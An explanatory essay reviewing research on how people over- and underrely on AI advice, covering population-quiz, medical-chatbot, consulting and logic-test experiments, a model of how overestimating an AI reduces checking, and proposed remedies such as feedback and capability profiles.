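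Overreliance is following a model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both definitions depend on whether the model turned out to be right, so neither implies that the user was unreasonable. Someone who can't check the answers but knows that the model is usually right will make the fewest mistakes by following it every time, even though this means overrelying on every wrong answer.

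### Right on average, wrong case by case

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a user follows 70 of its answers. If the user can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, they will follow about 49 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, even though their overall rate of trust matches the model's accuracy.

| | User follows | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 49 | 21 (underreliance) |
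| Model is wrong | 21 (overreliance) | 9 |

Suppose a model is right 70 times in 100, and a user follows 70 of its answers without being able to tell which are right. On average, the user follows 21 wrong answers and rejects 21 right ones, which makes 42 wrong calls. Following every answer would produce only 30. If the model is right 95 times in 100 and the user follows 95 of its answers in the same way, the user makes 9.5 wrong calls on average, nearly twice as many as by following every answer. A user can do better than following every answer only by following right answers more often than wrong ones.

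People barely managed this in an experiment reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025). In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The attributed choices actually came from earlier participants, so the advice was right 62.5 percent of the time, nearly as often as people's own first answers (62.7 percent).

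When a person's initial answer and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right, and people switched to the advice 58 percent of the time. The published averages imply that they switched in roughly 60 percent of cases where the advice was right and 57 percent where it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 63.1 percent, so switching barely improved it.

### Intelligence, feeling and advice

The same participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. The ten related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, averaged 59, and the ten related to feeling, such as guilt and happiness, averaged 12. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points on the scale. People who credited it with more feeling took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest these people may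 expect an emotional adviser to be volatile or biased, which would matter for a question about populations. An adviser's emotions might matter less, or even help, with a question about a marriage.

People who reported more trust in ChatGPT on this task also tended to follow its advice more (r = 0.58). But people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25) and, if anything, followed it less (r = -0.10). Measuring only stated trust would therefore have suggested that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people depend on it.

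These are correlations, and people who were already inclined to follow ChatGPT may have rated it more intelligent for that reason. Chen and colleagues' companion video raised ratings of models' cognitive abilities by half a point out of seven, but viewers did not adopt a model's answers more often. This is weak evidence against a causal link because, going by the slope in the population experiment, a rise of that size would increase advice-taking by less than 3 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues could easily have missed.

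### Do people avoid algorithms or prefer them?

Studies of older decision aids have reached opposite conclusions about how readily people rely on algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they have seen it beat a human forecaster, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people moved their numerical estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. They called this algorithm appreciation.

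The main difference is whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Those who preferred algorithmic advice generally hadn't seen how the algorithm performed, and could assume that a machine would be good with numbers. Colombatto and colleagues' participants were in a similar position. More than a third of the advice they saw was wrong, but nobody told them which answers were correct. They took the advice 57 percent of the time in the first half of the task and 60 percent in the second, and people who received more accurate advice were no more likely to take it.

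People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it is compared with. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and another person's.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite evidence that aversion to algorithms also depends on the kind of task and the stakes. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people discount algorithms' advice on matters they consider subjective, even where algorithms do better than people. Filiz and colleagues (2023) found that 71 percent of participants chose an algorithm for less serious decisions but only 51 percent for more serious ones. If the algorithm is the better judge in both cases, people reject it more often when a poor decision would do more harm.

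These findings apply only partly to chatbots. A typical decision aid in the older experiments did one job and produced a number, and participants soon learned how far off it was. A chatbot's wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one, and the user may never learn that it was wrong. Because the mistakes that set off aversion are harder to see, people would probably keep following a chatbot's answers until it made an obvious mistake. This is consistent with how parents lost confidence in the chatbot Dewey after it answered a question about car seats with brands of baby food.

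### Medical questions from the public

Medicine is a good test of reliance because models do well on medical exams and ordinary people can't easily check medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms, life and medical history as if it were their own. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

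Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Doctors had agreed on the best course of action beforehand, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

The models were very good at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, but the answers written by participants who used the models were far less accurate.

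| Who or what names a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened because models often didn't get the information they needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details, and more came out later in only seven of those 16. This is a failure of communication, and neither overreliance nor underreliance describes it well. A patient may not know which symptoms matter, so a doctor would ask about them.

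The second loss comes from how participants relied on the models. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. They would have done nearly as well by picking at random from the models' suggestions. They dropped correct suggestions and kept wrong ones, so they underrelied and overrelied on the models in the same answer.

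People without a chatbot were better at naming conditions. Just under half succeeded, and their odds of success were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. Most people in all four groups chose the wrong course of action, at about the same rate in each group. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but another held back a symptom and later used it to test what the chatbot had suggested.

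Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition while their users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. When a second model played the patient, it identified relevant conditions in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did, and its scores were unrelated to theirs across scenarios.

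All three models are now out of date. Newer ones may be better at eliciting symptoms that users leave out, which would reduce the first loss. More medical knowledge would do little to reduce the second, because the models already had enough and users didn't recognise the right suggestion when they saw it.

An earlier experiment, reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), looked at single written answers. A language model answered 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated 56 percent of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44 percent as low accuracy. About 300 laypeople then judged a selection of these answers alongside replies from the site's doctors.

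Participants rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and said they would be likely to follow them. They also couldn't tell which answers the doctors had written. They guessed correctly 50 to 53 percent of the time, although they rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. Some of this reflects the doctors' often hurried writing. Participants found the model's answers easier to understand, whether or not they were accurate.

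Two details make the result less alarming. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so not all of these answers were wrong. Participants also said what they would do about someone else's question, which is closer to stated trust than to reliance. Shekar and colleagues also found slight aversion to AI, as people trusted its accurate answers more when told that a doctor had given them.

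### Consultants and a problem outside the model's range

Professionals can rely too much on AI in their own field too. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group realistic work, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 percent higher. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84 percent of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it.

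Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 and could probably solve this particular problem, but the finding about people holds up well. The consultants could do the task and had every reason to do it properly, yet they still let a plausible wrong answer replace their own judgment. They couldn't tell from the problem that it, unlike the other 18, was outside the model's range.

### Judging one's own work with AI

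People who use a model have to judge the joint result of their own work and the model's. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the entrance test for US law schools, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on the same screen, and required them to consult it at least once per problem. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, people without AI had averaged 9.5 on the same problems.

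Aalto University announced the published version of this work in October 2025 under the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which is a stronger claim than the data support. In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues added a group without AI and offered everyone a bonus for judging their own scores accurately.

| Group | Actual score | Guessed score | Overestimate |
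|---|---|---|---|
| 245 people with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| 207 people without | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their scores on these problems both with and without ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised their actual scores and their estimates of their own scores by almost exactly the same amount. Both groups were also about equally poor at knowing which of their answers were right, with discrimination scores of 0.62 and 0.61.

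People sometimes underestimate themselves on tests. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a September 2026 experiment with 704 participants, reports that every group predicted too low a score on a final test of six questions, by between half a question and one question, including the group that had worked only with AI. The test's difficulty may explain this, since people tend to overrate themselves on hard tests and underrate themselves on easy ones. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links heavy or unreflective use of AI to poorer self-monitoring, but it focuses on negative effects, so it can't show how common they are.

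People using ChatGPT overestimated how many of the 20 problems it would have solved alone. They typically said about 17 or 18, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They may have overestimated their own results largely because they overestimated the model's.

Participants overestimated ChatGPT, yet in both experiments they scored slightly lower than it did alone, so on average they would have gained a little by accepting all its answers. In the first experiment, people who said they used it only to check their own answers averaged 10.5, compared with 13.0 for those who mostly pasted in the question and took the answer. This comparison is rough, because people chose their own approach and the published group averages don't quite add up to the overall one. Leading models would now probably solve nearly all these problems, so a user who guessed 17 out of 20 might be underestimating them.

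### How a better model can produce worse results

An overestimate can also do harm by making people check less. Qi and Wang work this out in a mathematical model of someone who completes projects with an AI. The worker spends a fixed time setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time t checking and correcting the result. With a limited number of hours, more checking means fewer projects:

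expected successes = (1 − e^(−a − t)) × total hours / (t + set-up time)

Here a is the AI's ability on this kind of work, and the AI working alone succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a). The worker picks the t that would give the most successes if their estimate of a were correct.

A hypothetical worker has 100 hours and a set-up time of one hour. An hour of the worker's checking fixes a faulty result 63 percent of the time. The worker always believes *a* is 2.3 times its true value.

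| AI's real success rate | Rate the worker believes | Checking per project | Successes | Successes with an accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 hours | 32 | 32 |
| 14% | 29% | 0.61 hours | 33 | 34 |
| 26% | 50% | none | 26 | 37 |

The second AI is nearly twice as good as the first, but the worker now thinks checking is a waste of time and rushes through 100 projects, most of which fail. The result is worse than having no AI. If the AI keeps improving, results recover. In this example, once it succeeds half the time without help, skipping the checks is the right choice and the overestimate no longer does harm.

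Qi and Wang prove that such a dip occurs whenever the overestimate is proportionally large enough. A worker who underestimates the AI checks too much, so results improve more slowly than they could, but they never fall as the AI gets better. This is a reason to worry more about overestimates. The reason is stronger where failures do damage, because the formula includes no loss from a failed project beyond the time spent on it.

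The dip depends on people overestimating the AI more as it improves. If they overrated a weak model but judged a strong one correctly, better models would give better results. Qi and Wang show what could happen under stated assumptions, but they don't measure how much people actually overestimate AI. In the examples from Vafa and colleagues and from He and colleagues, where an improved model also did harm, users handed over the wrong questions or decisions. Here the worker uses the AI for the right job but stops looking at the output.

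Employers and workers may also want different amounts of checking. The employer usually pays for each use of the AI, so a worker who hurries through many projects raises the employer's costs. In the model, a worker who slightly underrates the AI can be more profitable than one who judges it correctly. An employer therefore clearly benefits from correcting overestimates but does not always benefit from correcting underestimates.

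### Less trust or better decisions

A remedy can change how often people follow a model without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example of 100 questions, suppose a warning cuts the share of answers that the user follows from 70 to 50 percent, for right and wrong answers alike. Overreliance falls from 21 cases to 15, but underreliance rises from 21 to 35, so total mistakes rise from 42 to 50. The warning helps only if following a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is quite possible in medicine. A study that reports only lower trust, or only less overreliance, can't show whether people made better decisions.

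Two remedies have helped people judge when to trust a model, in at least one experiment each. When a model's wording matched its internal confidence, readers were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When a model was presented as less humanlike, more people delegated the right problems to it.

### Feedback and practice

Feedback can improve decisions when it is prompt and complete, as it was in Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, but people rarely get such feedback in ordinary use. According to work by De Véricourt and Gurkan that Qi and Wang cite, people usually find out whether a machine was right only when they follow its advice. An editor who rejects a model's headline never learns how many readers it would have drawn. Someone who starts with a low opinion of a model may therefore never see the evidence that would change their mind. Models also change every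 few months, so what a user has learned about one may not apply to the next.

Feedback can also be about the user. *Designing Against Deskilling* compared five conditions: no AI, AI alone, AI with feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking, AI with a reward for effort, and AI with both. According to the paper's title, the feedback reduced cognitive offloading, meaning that people left less of the thinking to the assistant. But it did not measurably improve their predictions of their own scores or their sense of which answers were right. This is evidence that feedback can make people do more of the work themselves, which may well help them learn, but it doesn't follow that they will consult the assistant at the right moments.

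A tutorial tested in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) had mixed effects for a related reason. The study's 249 participants answered logic questions with advice from an AI, and the tutorial showed those who overrated themselves how they had really done. It brought some improvement in how they relied on the AI, but it may also have left some participants feeling superior to it, which would make them more likely to reject good advice. People deciding whether to take advice have to judge the AI's ability as well as their own, and telling them only about their own mistakes doesn't correct their view of the AI.

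### Teaching people about models

The obvious remedy is to teach people where a model fails. They can learn this when the boundary is easy to see, like the coloured borders in the delegation experiment, but the consultants had no such border. Some consultants received a short training session on how to use GPT-4 well. On the problem outside the model's range, about 60 percent of them answered correctly, compared with 70 percent of those who had the model but no training. The training may have made the model's wrong answer more persuasive. It didn't cover where the model fails, so the result isn't an argument against teaching that.

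General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to help much either. In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.21 and 0.20), and they scored no higher. In the second experiment they were also a little worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Robin Welsch, the study's senior author, concludes in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy "might be very technical" and may not help people work with AI.

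That may be so, but these correlations only weakly support it. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. More importantly, the literacy scores were self-ratings. People who habitually overrate themselves will claim both to know a lot about AI and to have solved a lot of problems, so the two will correlate even if real knowledge has no effect. A fair test would measure knowledge with questions that have right answers, or teach a random half of the participants and compare their decisions with everyone else's. So far, the evidence links higher self-rated literacy to slightly more confidence but not to better decisions.

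### Predicting success before asking

Users would need little training if something could predict, question by question, whether a model will succeed. The simplest way to get such a prediction is to ask the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could do than for tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

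Each model then received a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The tasks were chosen so that a model would succeed on half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to turn down contracts after some failures and made a growing profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and made almost no profit. Claude earned more because it could already tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones to some degree, and it began to decline those that looked least promising. Its ability to tell them apart had not improved.

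By the same reasoning, a user with some ability to spot bad answers can gain by becoming more suspicious, because the first answers they reject will mostly be bad, whereas a user without that ability will reject good and bad answers alike. A model's forecast of its own success is more useful for ranking tasks than for deciding whether a particular one is safe to delegate. Barkan and colleagues also found that several models grew more overconfident as they worked through long tasks, when a user would most want a reliable warning.

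Outside predictions can do better. The ADeLe Team describes a method, published in *Nature* in 2026, that rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Testing a model on many rated questions produces a capability profile, which shows how quickly its success falls as each demand rises. A statistical model then compares this profile with the demands of a new question to estimate the chance of a right answer. One of the 18 ratings is for the time a person would need, which is the only measure METR uses. The team reports that the other ratings improve the predictions substantially. The 18 kinds of demand are fixed in advance, so they don't shift when new models change the correlations between benchmarks.

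For 15 models, the method's discrimination on questions from tasks it had not seen ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. Steyvers and colleagues' readers scored about 0.60, even though they could see the model's answer and explanation. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the difference matters for decisions. In the earlier example, the model is right 70 times in 100. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a user with a discrimination of 0.60 can do no better, to the nearest whole question, than to follow every answer and be wrong 30 times. A user with a predictor at 0.85 could reduce the wrong calls to about 20.

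The models in that analysis, such as GPT-4o and o1, date from early 2025 or before, and every new model needs its own profile. Hardly any user would read 18 scores before asking a question, so software would have to apply the profile for them, perhaps by flagging a request that the model will probably get wrong. The ADeLe Team reports how well the profiles predict models' answers, but doesn't test whether people who see the predictions make better decisions. A trial of such flags would need to count both the good answers people reject and the bad answers they follow, because frequent warnings may lead people to reject more answers, whether right or wrong.
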